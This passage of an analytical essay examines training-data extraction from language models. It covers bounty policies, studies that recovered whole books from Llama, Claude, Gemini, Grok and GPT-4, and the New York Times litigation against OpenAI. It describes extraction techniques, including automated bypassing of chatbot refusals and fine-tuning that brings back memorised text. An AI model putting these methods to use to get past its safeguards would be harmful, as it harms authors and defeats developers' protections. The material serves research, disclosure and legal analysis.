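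In the NIST catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model one sentence of a New York Times article and had it continue the text repeatedly, recovering fragments of copyrighted text. They therefore class the copying of published journalism as an attack on privacy, while Google would treat it as a complaint about content. These classifications conflict less than they seem to, because Vassilev and colleagues are cataloguing what attackers can do and leave organisations to decide how much risk to accept, whereas a company running a bounty has to decide what to pay for.

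The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community organisation, ranks the ten most serious risks in software built on language models. Its *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers personal and financial details, among other things, and the same risk ranks second in the 2026 revision, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. A medical record clearly belongs in this category, but copyright alone does not make a page of a novel sensitive.

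OWASP's 2025 entry also links to three techniques in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. They are inferring whether a record was in the training data, "inverting" a model, and stealing the model. Inversion is the closest to training-data extraction, but the term also covers older attacks on other kinds of system. Marshall and colleagues give the example of reconstructing the faces used to train a facial recognition model. A company that follows these links would learn to look for leaks of training data, but it could not tell from the techniques' names whether published text counts.

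### Can public text leak?

Google excludes public training data, Microsoft rates its recovery Low, and OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that return what a search would find. All three assume that public information has no confidentiality to breach. This also fits how attackers behave, since someone who can find a document with a search engine has no reason to pay for thousands of prompts to extract it from a chatbot.

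The argument that once-public data is harmless is weaker when the page is no longer public. Anderson's point about the right to be forgotten applies here. Lasso's investigation found that Copilot could read private projects, including one of Lasso's own that had briefly been made public by mistake. In January 2025 the researchers also used Copilot to retrieve code for a tool allegedly built to get around Microsoft's safety measures. Microsoft had taken legal action over the tool, and the code had disappeared from GitHub, which suggests that even a company that considers once-public data harmless may want some of it to stay deleted.

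Whether deleting a web page affects how its extracted text is rated depends on how each company words its rule. OpenAI's example concerns information people can find now, so it would not cover a deleted page. Google says "public" without specifying when. Microsoft's definition depends on the data's original purpose, but its example of reconstruction is a copy that the attacker could not have made "without access to the model", which would include a deleted page and exclude a licence that anyone can download.

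Another objection is that facts scattered across the web do more harm when combined. Someone's employer, street and daily routine may each be public, but few people would bother to connect them. Severity tables don't account for this because they grade each record by its class and can't grade a combination. Anderson describes a related problem in deciding what to remove from training data, using an invented group chat about a woman's divorce. Her friends' messages may reveal as much about her as her own do, even if no single message looks sensitive.

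This is a good objection to treating public facts as harmless, but it has less to do with extraction. The researchers who found the name of a person's cat used a tool that searched the web, and it would have worked just as well if the model had memorised nothing about the owner. Extraction normally recovers a passage someone had already put together, such as the contact details GPT-2 reproduced. Limiting what AI agents may search for would address the problem more directly than rating memorised text as more severe.

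People also share information in one setting that can hurt them in another, as Carlini and colleagues noted about contact details posted for a software project. Models can make the problem worse by mixing up their sources. Anderson repeats an example from the GPT-2 study in which the model began with the memorised Instagram biography of a pornography producer, then described an American fashion model as a pornographic actress. The biography was public and no security measure had failed, but the fashion model would have had good reason to complain. Her complaint would be about a false statement, so Google's separate channel for inaccurate content is a reasonable place to send it.

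The companies' best reply to these objections is that a bounty exists to find discrete faults that engineers can fix. Google's rules for its abuse bounty distinguish a security loophole, which "requires a fix", from a risk inherent in a useful feature. Piao and colleagues found that companies gave various reasons for excluding AI problems. Some called the behaviour expected, some saw no demonstrable impact and some could not reproduce the problem reliably. OpenAI's reason was that some problems "cannot be fixed directly". A company may still consider a problem important after excluding it from a bounty, and the law may still require the company to report a leak.

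At Google's old minimum of $100, paying separately for each of the 27,171 passages from ChatGPT would have cost $2.7 million, for text that was already on the web. Google's rules prevented this by letting staff treat closely related reports as one. Someone would still have to read them all, which can be a heavy burden. The open-source bounty closed because it received so many automated reports.

The companies accept or reject extraction reports mainly according to how secret the text is, not whether the problem can be fixed. A memorised patient note is no easier to remove from a model's weights than a memorised licence, yet Google accepts a report of the note and Microsoft rates it Important. OpenAI blocked the attack on ChatGPT even though the passages that Nasr and colleagues had verified were all public. A company can use secrecy as its test without claiming that only secret text can do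 harm.

The phone number shows the weakness of a rule that doesn't depend on whether the information is still available. A company could block one number with a filter much more easily than it could stop a model from reproducing thousands of novels, but Google's criteria probably exclude both. A better test would be whether a stranger could still get the information without the model. A number from a deleted page would then count as a leak, but a licence or a page of a novel still on sale would not, so the novel's author would have to rely on copyright.

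## Whole books from commercial chatbots: a copyright finding reported like a security flaw

Most extraction studies before 2025 recovered short passages and reported an average rate across the training data. That average is of little use in a copyright case, which concerns particular books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorisation one book at a time. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training.

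### The Llama study

The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. This is stricter than it sounds, because the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

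Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the most. It averaged only about 0.6% across Books3, but had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It had also memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% and 6% for two models of similar size from other developers. Longer prompts again extracted more text. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

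This would be an impractical way to steal a book, because it takes half of the text to get the other half. To get the near-exact copy of the Harry Potter book, however, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama only the opening words. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, and their program then inserted the next chapter heading. They call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

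To check for false positives, they also ran a negative control, the same test on text that the models could not have memorised. They tested Llama on four books published in 2025, after its training had ended. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every passage had less than one chance in a quadrillion of appearing, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tried books from the collection on Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The only parts of a Ta-Nehisi Coates book that Phi 4 reproduced were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

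### Four production models

The version of Llama in this study had no chatbot training, refusals or filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models that had all three: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 on 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States.

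For each book, the researchers gave the model a sentence or two from the beginning and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the text, until the model refused, reached an ending or used up a fixed number of requests. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, and the researchers got past the refusals with an automated method that others had already published. For the Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1.

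The outputs were less exact than Llama's, so Ahmed and colleagues needed a measure that tolerated small differences without counting chance matches. Their software finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and the output. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The score is

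near-verbatim recall = m / |B|,

where m is the number of matching words in the surviving passages and |B| is the number of words in the book. Words in the gaps don't count towards m. In one output from *Frankenstein*, for example, the software joined six fragments into a passage of 141 matching words, which was long enough to count. The measure misses passages that come out in the wrong order, so it tends to give too low a figure.

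The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows. The costs include the requests to continue but not the earlier attempts to get past refusals.

| Model | Refusals bypassed? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
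| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The main exception was Claude, which reproduced over 94% of four books, two of them in copyright (the Harry Potter book and *1984*), and at least 32% of three more. The researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama had memorised heavily, so they would probably have extracted less of a typical novel. For one of the 13 books, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, extraction failed at the first step on all four models. It also failed at that step for the negative control, a novel published on 31 July 2025.

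A low score doesn't show that a model has memorised little. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words of the Harry Potter book and refused to continue after the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. They also warn against using the scores to rank the models, because they chose different settings for each and mostly report the best single run.

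The score also leaves out text that could matter in a copyright case, because copyright can protect more than an author's exact words. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the same characters and much the same events, but its recall was exactly zero, which a security researcher would record as a failed extraction.

### Ninety days' notice for a book on sale

Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days, as Nasr and colleagues had done with the ChatGPT attack. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. By 29 November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, though the researchers do not say that their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some systems. They published in January 2026 and released full outputs only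 for two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

Coordinated disclosure normally protects people by keeping a flaw secret until the company has fixed it. This does little for a novelist whose book is already on sale. Extracting the Harry Potter book from Claude took 480 requests, and anyone who wants a free copy can find a pirated one more easily. Blocking the requests would also be an incomplete fix, because the book would remain in the model's weights.

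The company receiving the notice may also be the opponent of the book's author in court. Anthropic and OpenAI were both already defending copyright suits. When a researcher reports an ordinary software flaw, the company and its customers usually both want it fixed. Here, ninety days' notice gives the company time to suppress an output before an author's lawyer can test for it. The author may prefer this if she mainly wants the copying to stop, but not if she needs proof that the model contains her book.

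The researchers still had good reason to disclose the method. A method that extracts a novel despite a chatbot's refusals might also extract confidential information, and they could not know what else people would try it on. Waiting 90 days was little trouble for them. But Google's and Microsoft's bounty rules give a report like this low priority.

### Five words or thirty-seven

The largest claim about commercial models came two months later, when *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that, after fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books. Mireshghallah had argued in 2025 that researchers paid too much attention to memorisation. Jane Ginsburg, another of the paper's four authors, teaches at Columbia Law School.

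Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model to turn plot summaries into prose, using books by one author. They then tested the models on a total of 81 books left out of the fine-tuning. They split each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at half its length, keeping the order of events. The fine-tuned model wrote a full version from each summary 100 times. In some experiments the test book was by the same author as the fine-tuning books. In others, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on Haruki Murakami's books and tested it on books by 32 other authors.

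Liu and colleagues counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within a run of five or more words that matched any of the outputs, after removing five-word overlaps with the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%. After fine-tuning, the average across the three models was 35.2% for books by the same author and 48.5% for books by other authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as training on living authors, but computer-generated stories worked much less well. They concluded that fine-tuning on real books brings back text the models had already memorised.

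Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts part of this but rejects the headline figure. Cooper is not a neutral party. Cooper co-wrote both of the earlier studies of whole books and worked for Microsoft until December 2025. Cooper says the critique takes no position on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Cooper says people considering lawsuits prompted the critique by asking about the study and wanting to cite it, which resembles the motive Carlini gave when he wrote about his privacy papers.

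Cooper disputes the short matches, which make up most of the coverage, but not the long passages. DeepSeek produced more than 400 consecutive words of a Joan Didion essay from a summary, which does not happen by chance.

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction. Five words are too few because a model could write a phrase like "two cups on the table", Cooper's example, without having seen any particular book. Five words come to about seven tokens. If a model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.5, it will produce the phrase about once in 128 attempts, so the phrase is more likely than not to appear in 100 attempts. At the same probability per token, a 50-token passage would practically never appear.

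The volume of output makes this worse. A book with 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 outputs, about 100 times the length of the book. A phrase that matched once would count everywhere it occurred in the book. Cooper found that in 24 of 243 pairings of a book and a model, the paper reported coverage of 20–51% even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was based on.

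Cooper's other main objection is that the summaries may reveal the book's wording. In an invented example, a book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A capable model could write the book's sentence from those details. The software would count the sentence as memorised, because the summary and the output share no run of five words. For GPT-4o, the researchers' code also included an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order.

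Liu and colleagues could have measured both problems with a negative control, by running the whole procedure on novels published after the models were trained, but the version Cooper reviewed did not include this test. It did include the test with computer-generated stories, which the paper described as giving "near-zero extraction". In that test, GPT-4o's coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4%, about three times the 6.3% measured before any fine-tuning, while the longest match stayed at 18 words.

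### The revised paper

Cooper reviewed an earlier version of the paper by Liu and colleagues. A later version doesn't cite the critique, but it has new evidence on several of these points, including a breakdown of coverage by match length. When the training and test authors differed, matches of five to nine words supplied 76.6% of the coverage and matches of 50 words or more supplied 5.6%. If that 5.6% share applies to the average coverage of 48.5%, passages of 50 words or more covered a little under 3% of a typical book.

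They also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books covered 0.9% of each other on average. When the researchers compared a book with outputs the models had written for a different book, the average was 11.1%. They point out that this is well below their main results, but it is also nearly a third of the average for same-author tests, so chance matches are not negligible. This control also can't detect leakage from the summaries, because the models had received summaries of the wrong book. The test Cooper asked for, using unseen books and summaries of those books, would probably give a higher figure.

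In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues tested for leakage separately by measuring how closely each summary resembled its excerpt and checking whether closer summaries led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, they found almost no relationship, with every correlation between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence that the summaries did not produce the long passages, though Cooper had never suggested they did. But the test used only the longest match for each excerpt, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of short matches.

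Liu and colleagues have better evidence in the finding that coverage was much higher for popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between a book's coverage and its number of Goodreads ratings. A model that only rearranged the words of a summary should do about as well on an obscure novel as on a famous one. Popular books may use more predictable phrases, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some of the short matches are therefore probably memorised text, though nobody yet knows how many.

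Fine-tuning on one author's books can make a model reproduce long passages by other authors, as one would expect from the work of Nasr and colleagues. The paper's abstract uses the 85–90% figure, although this is not the share of a book that a user could read. It also uses the phrase "near-zero extraction".

### The cost of copying a book

Cooper also objected that the paper did not report what the experiments cost, and estimated that those on GPT-4o alone cost between $11,500 and $14,400. That comes to roughly $140–180 for each of the 81 books. Anyone extracting a book this way would also need a copy of it to write the summaries, pick the matching fragments out of the output and put them in order.

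Security researchers report what an attack costs because the cost helps determine who would attempt it. Someone after a working password or a rival's trade secret might spend $120, since the information could be worth far more and may not be for sale. A pirate has no reason to spend more on extracting a novel than it costs in a shop, and so would have no reason to extract the near-complete Harry Potter book from Claude or the fragments from GPT-4o.

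Price matters in copyright law too, because fair use depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the original, and a copy that costs more than the original will replace few sales. Liu and colleagues ask why anyone would "comply with a paywall" if a chatbot would deliver the text. Cooper answers that few people would pay hundreds of dollars for scattered pieces of a book they could buy whole for much less.

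That answer works against *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* but less well against the earlier study. Gemini produced about three quarters of the Harry Potter book for $2.44, and nobody had to bypass a refusal. At that price, the main obstacle is the quality of the copy. About a quarter of the text would be missing, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the models often filled such gaps with plausible invented passages about the right characters. Someone who didn't own the book could not tell which parts were Rowling's. Llama's copy didn't have this defect, but a reader would need the hardware to run a model with 70 billion weights.

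Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) argues that even accurate extracts seldom compete with a book. The organisation compares them to the snippets in Google Books, which an American appeals court held to be fair use in 2015, and thinks exaggerating the threat would lead companies to block legitimate uses. The comparison suits isolated passages like those that fine-tuning brought out, but not 95.8% of a novel in the right order. Even then, the price of extracting that much text may keep it from replacing many sales.

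The effort needed to extract a copy also affects who should be held responsible for it. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against the developer is stronger when simple prompts produce infringing text, and weaker when a user has to run hundreds or thousands of prompts to get it. On that view, the Harry Potter results would support a stronger case against Google than against OpenAI, since extraction worked immediately on Gemini but took over 5,000 attempts on GPT-4.1. A security team would also treat Gemini as the more urgent problem.

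An extraction rate still does not measure infringement. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) points out that some courts have relied heavily on computer-science research even though the relationship between memorisation and legal copying remains unclear. Near-verbatim recall shows what one determined user obtained. To estimate lost sales, a court would also want to know how many readers would go to that trouble, and whether they would otherwise have bought the book.

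American courts sometimes consider security in copyright cases. In the Google Books case, the authors feared that hackers would steal Google's complete scans. Liu and colleagues recount that the courts in that case and a similar one found the security measures "impressive" and the fears "hypothetical", and argue that a developer whose model leaks books should not benefit from that reasoning. Cooper and colleagues doubt that people will pirate books by "hacking" a model, but agree that the possibility complicates a fair-use defence.

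If courts accept the comparison, the 90-day notice may help authors in a way that has little to do with secrecy, by making it harder for the companies to call the risk hypothetical. It records that four companies learned on 9 September 2025 that their products could reproduce long passages of books in copyright, and that some of those products still could three months later.

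## The New York Times and OpenAI: evidence of copying or hacking?

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement. Its complaint included more than a hundred examples of Times articles that OpenAI's models had memorised, many of them in Exhibit J. In these examples GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, reproduced long passages almost word for word.

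OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the accusation at length. OpenAI said this person needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug that OpenAI had promised to address, and used "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. It said the person also had to supply parts of the articles, nearly all of which were already on other public websites. OpenAI added that "normal people" do not use its products this way.

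The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) calls the hacking accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". The Times said it had given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its own articles to see whether the model would continue them. It had to test the model this way because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

The Times has the stronger argument about method. Its consultant used the standard test for memorisation, which Carlini and colleagues had run on GPT-Neo. OpenAI had described regurgitation itself as "a rare bug" in a blog post the month before. If that is the bug OpenAI meant, the Times exploited GPT-4's tendency to repeat its training data, which is the tendency the newspaper was trying to prove.

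The number of attempts is harder to interpret. If the consultant tried tens of thousands of articles once each and about a hundred worked, GPT-4 had memorised only a small share of the archive well enough to repeat it. If the consultant tried a hundred articles hundreds of times each, GPT-4 had memorised all of them but seldom reproduced them. Either way, the examples are good evidence that GPT-4 memorised articles but poor evidence of how often it reproduces them. The parties were still disputing the details two years later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant.

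### Could a prompt be a computer crime?

OpenAI accused the Times of breaking OpenAI's terms of use, not an anti-hacking law. Its motion asked the court to dismiss all or part of four of the newspaper's claims.

The main American law on unauthorised access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has been given. Victims can also sue, but usually only if the offence cost them at least $5,000 within a year.

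In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. This broke his department's rules, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database. Under this reading, people exceed their access only by getting into parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. The Court worried that a broader reading would make criminals of millions of people for breaking an employer's computer policy or a website's terms. It left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

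Two decisions by the federal appeals court for the western states suggest when access counts as unauthorised. In 2022 the court held that hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not accessed them without authorisation, because anyone could view them. A trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2016, however, the appeals court had ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. Breaking the terms of use would not by itself have made the access unauthorised, but continuing after Facebook had withdrawn permission did.

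None of these cases involved a chatbot. Under their reasoning, someone who types the opening of an article into GPT-4 from their own account has not broken the Act, because the account entitles them to send prompts and the model answers in the usual way. That conclusion would change if they used a stolen password, kept opening new accounts after OpenAI had banned them, or used prompts to make an AI agent open another customer's files, which are off limits in the sense that *Van Buren* requires.

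The best argument for applying the Act to extraction is that refusals and filters are technical barriers, so a person who gets past one has entered a forbidden area. Blocking a passage does make a company's wishes known. But the weights have no separate area for forbidden text, and refusals are unreliable barriers, since a model may refuse a request and then comply when someone rewords or repeats it. A court would have to stretch the idea of a locked folder a long way to cover a barrier that works on some tries and not others. The Times's method would make a weak test case because, as the paper describes it, the newspaper supplied text and let the model continue it.

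The consultant may still have broken a contract, because OpenAI's terms forbade automated extraction and the tens of thousands of attempts were probably automated. OpenAI could close the account or sue for damages, though it would struggle to show much loss from a customer who paid for each request. Such a breach would not ordinarily make the outputs inadmissible in a civil trial. It could also count as a security incident in the U.S. Code's broad sense without being a crime.

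### What the accusation concedes

Calling the test a hack shifts responsibility from OpenAI to the person writing the prompts, which helps OpenAI somewhat in court. The Times claims, among other things, that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users, and that claim requires a user who infringed. A newspaper cannot infringe its own copyright, so the claim fails if only the paper's consultant ever obtained the articles.

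In April 2025, the federal trial court hearing the case let this claim go ahead (Southern District of New York, 2025). Judge Sidney Stein also allowed the main claims of direct infringement but dismissed others, including one for unfair competition. At this stage a judge must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the opinion did not settle whether ordinary users were extracting articles.

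The hacking accusation hurts OpenAI on the claim about training, because nobody can exploit a bug to get an article out of a model unless the model has memorised it, the prompt contains it or the system looks it up. Whether the weights are then a copy in law is a separate question, which a German court has considered in *GEMA v OpenAI*. The point that the articles were on many other websites doesn't help OpenAI much either, because it may explain why GPT-4 memorised them but doesn't give OpenAI permission to copy them.

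The accusation may also weaken any comparison with Google Books, where the risk of hacking was hypothetical. OpenAI told a court in the same circuit that someone had hacked its products and obtained newspaper articles. If the judge took this literally, the Times could argue that OpenAI's safeguards had already failed.

OpenAI later used milder language, calling the newspaper's prompting "a clear misuse of our products" on its page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. By 2026 OpenAI had also hired an expert to try to force articles out of its models, and it used the results in its defence.

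### Twenty-four outputs in 20 million chats

The Times's case is now grouped with suits by Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and the publishers of the *New York Daily News* and other papers. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI and the publishers each asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%, or about one in 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest passages OpenAI cites from these searches are 43 and 29 words, and the shorter one is below the usual research minimum of about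 37 words.

The publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and settled for 20 million. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample on privacy grounds, but Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence, ordered it to do so. According to The Decoder, one purpose of the logs was to clarify whether the Times had manipulated its evidence, so OpenAI's accusation helped justify a search of its own records. Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

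In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the sample. They allege (News Plaintiffs, 2026) that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting them after Wang ordered it to stop in May 2025. They also say it replaced about a tenth of the conversations in the agreed sample with others. The first version OpenAI delivered contained 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made the data "unusable". A later version had fewer, but still hid many of the publishers' names and web addresses. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation.

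Some of these objections affect the figure of 24 more than others. A redacted name in the middle of a sentence splits one long match into two short ones, so heavy redaction could hide copied text. Deletion could matter too, since someone who used ChatGPT to read a paywalled article might be more likely than other users to delete the chat. But the publishers' most specific complaint about the replacements is that they included too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages. In those conversations, the model could copy an article from the retrieved page without having memorised it. The complaint therefore matters for the publishers' separate claims about web browsing but has little to do with extraction.

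A second set of conversations helped the publishers less than they might have hoped. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If the filter were the only reason for the low rate, these logs should have contained many more copied articles. But the trade publication PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the parties' first expert reports identified only 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations. The total suggests these were the 20 million and the 88 million combined. The rate would then be about half the one OpenAI reported for the smaller sample, although the experts may not all have counted in the same way.

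So word-for-word copying of these articles was probably rare in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. But OpenAI reads too much into the figure. Most people in the sample were not asking for news articles, and even a tiny rate can produce many copies across a billion users. The sample also leaves out businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). The publishers say OpenAI destroyed virtually all of the API logs. They also say it had searched those logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the Times sued, so OpenAI could apparently search its records for particular articles.

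### Forced extraction and realistic conditions

OpenAI also reports tests in which experts prompted the models directly. Its own expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. In a second test, he used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each news outlet, and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis ran a much larger test, with over 250 million prompts and some models that were never public. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and an average of less than 4.4% of the text of each of those.

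OpenAI contrasts the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that the authors' experts obtained in the Google Books case. In a 1,000-word article, 4.4% is 44 words, which would not replace a newspaper subscription. But 4.4% is an average, so a few articles may have come out nearly whole, and a copyright owner can sue over those. The share of articles, 2.6%, is also more significant than it looks, since it would be 156,000 of the roughly six million articles that the Times alone is suing over.

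Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge whether training is transformative by "outputs under realistic conditions". A transformative use is one with a new purpose, which favours fair use. Sag filed the brief in support of neither side, though he thinks the case for fair use is strong and OpenAI has quoted him in its publicity. He relies on earlier cases in which courts allowed technical copying that did not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience. On that reasoning, Exhibit J should count for little, because the audience was a consultant working for the newspaper that owned the articles.

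This is a sensible way to estimate harm to a newspaper's sales, though a security engineer would want a worst-case test instead. Even in a copyright case, realistic conditions can change, because someone who works out how to obtain articles can package the method so that other people need only click a button. According to PPC Land, the publishers list tools built on OpenAI's platform with names such as Bypass Paywall and Remove Paywall. These may fetch articles from the web rather than from the model's memory, but they suggest that some ordinary users want the text.

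The American government has taken OpenAI's side on training. In its statement to the court, the United States (2026) warned that a misunderstanding of fair use could hold back scientific progress. Sag points out that the government separates training from any later infringing outputs. If the court agreed, OpenAI could win on training and still be liable for articles that ChatGPT reproduced.

The two sides answered each other's motions on 23 October 2026. OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 in 20 million, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a site that tracks such cases. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' arguments. They said that copying whole articles for training served the same purpose as the originals, delivering news, and that OpenAI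 has the burden of disproving harm to their market. They also said that the companies' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise.

Stein had not ruled on these motions by late November 2026, and his ruling may not settle the dispute over hacking. The publishers have not yet asked for judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs. They say the court must first decide whether to punish the company over the logs.

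### Who may test a model

Researchers and rights holders who test a commercial model without permission run little risk of prosecution. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, or merely for breaking the terms of a public website. A company can still sue, and the policy defines security research as testing for a security flaw. If extraction exploits a vulnerability, as the word "hack" implies, a researcher who looks for it can claim the protection for security research, but if it is only a copyright problem, a newspaper checking for its own articles probably cannot.

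A second law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the request failed. The Office concluded that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' power to set terms and close accounts, which an exemption would not have changed.

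Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed a remedy for that obstacle a few months earlier, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue anyone who tests models in good faith and follows rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked companies not to suspend these testers' accounts, and to let independent reviewers decide who qualifies for this protection so that companies could not favour friendly researchers.

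This would suit researchers like Nasr and colleagues, who disclosed their attack before publishing, better than it would suit the Times. The newspaper complained to OpenAI in April 2023, eight months before it sued, but it could have lost its evidence if it had also handed over a working method. A safe harbour for rights holders would need to let them run tests and keep the results private until they sue. In return, they could limit their tests to text they own and record every attempt, including failures.

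American courts already let rights holders keep some of their prompts private. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by book authors, OpenAI asked for every prompt the plaintiffs' lawyers had tried, including those that had not helped their case. A judge ruled in 2024 that the unused prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking and could stay private, as Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains. The ruling spares lawyers from doing their opponents' research, but it also lets plaintiffs present their successful prompts without disclosing how many others failed.

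Funding can also cast doubt on a test. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' lawyers paid for one of the main studies they cited and didn't disclose the payment. The court granted OpenAI's motion to strike in October 2026, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

The Times argues that it would not have needed to test GPT-4 if OpenAI had disclosed its training data. The lawsuit eventually gave the publishers access to the data, on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and later accused OpenAI's engineers of erasing their work. OpenAI said that the Times had asked for the change that caused the problem and that no data was lost. A public list of sources would have been easier for everyone and would have shown which articles OpenAI had copied for training, but the Times would still have had to prompt GPT-4 to find out which ones it could repeat.

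## GEMA v OpenAI: whether a model that memorised a text holds a copy of it

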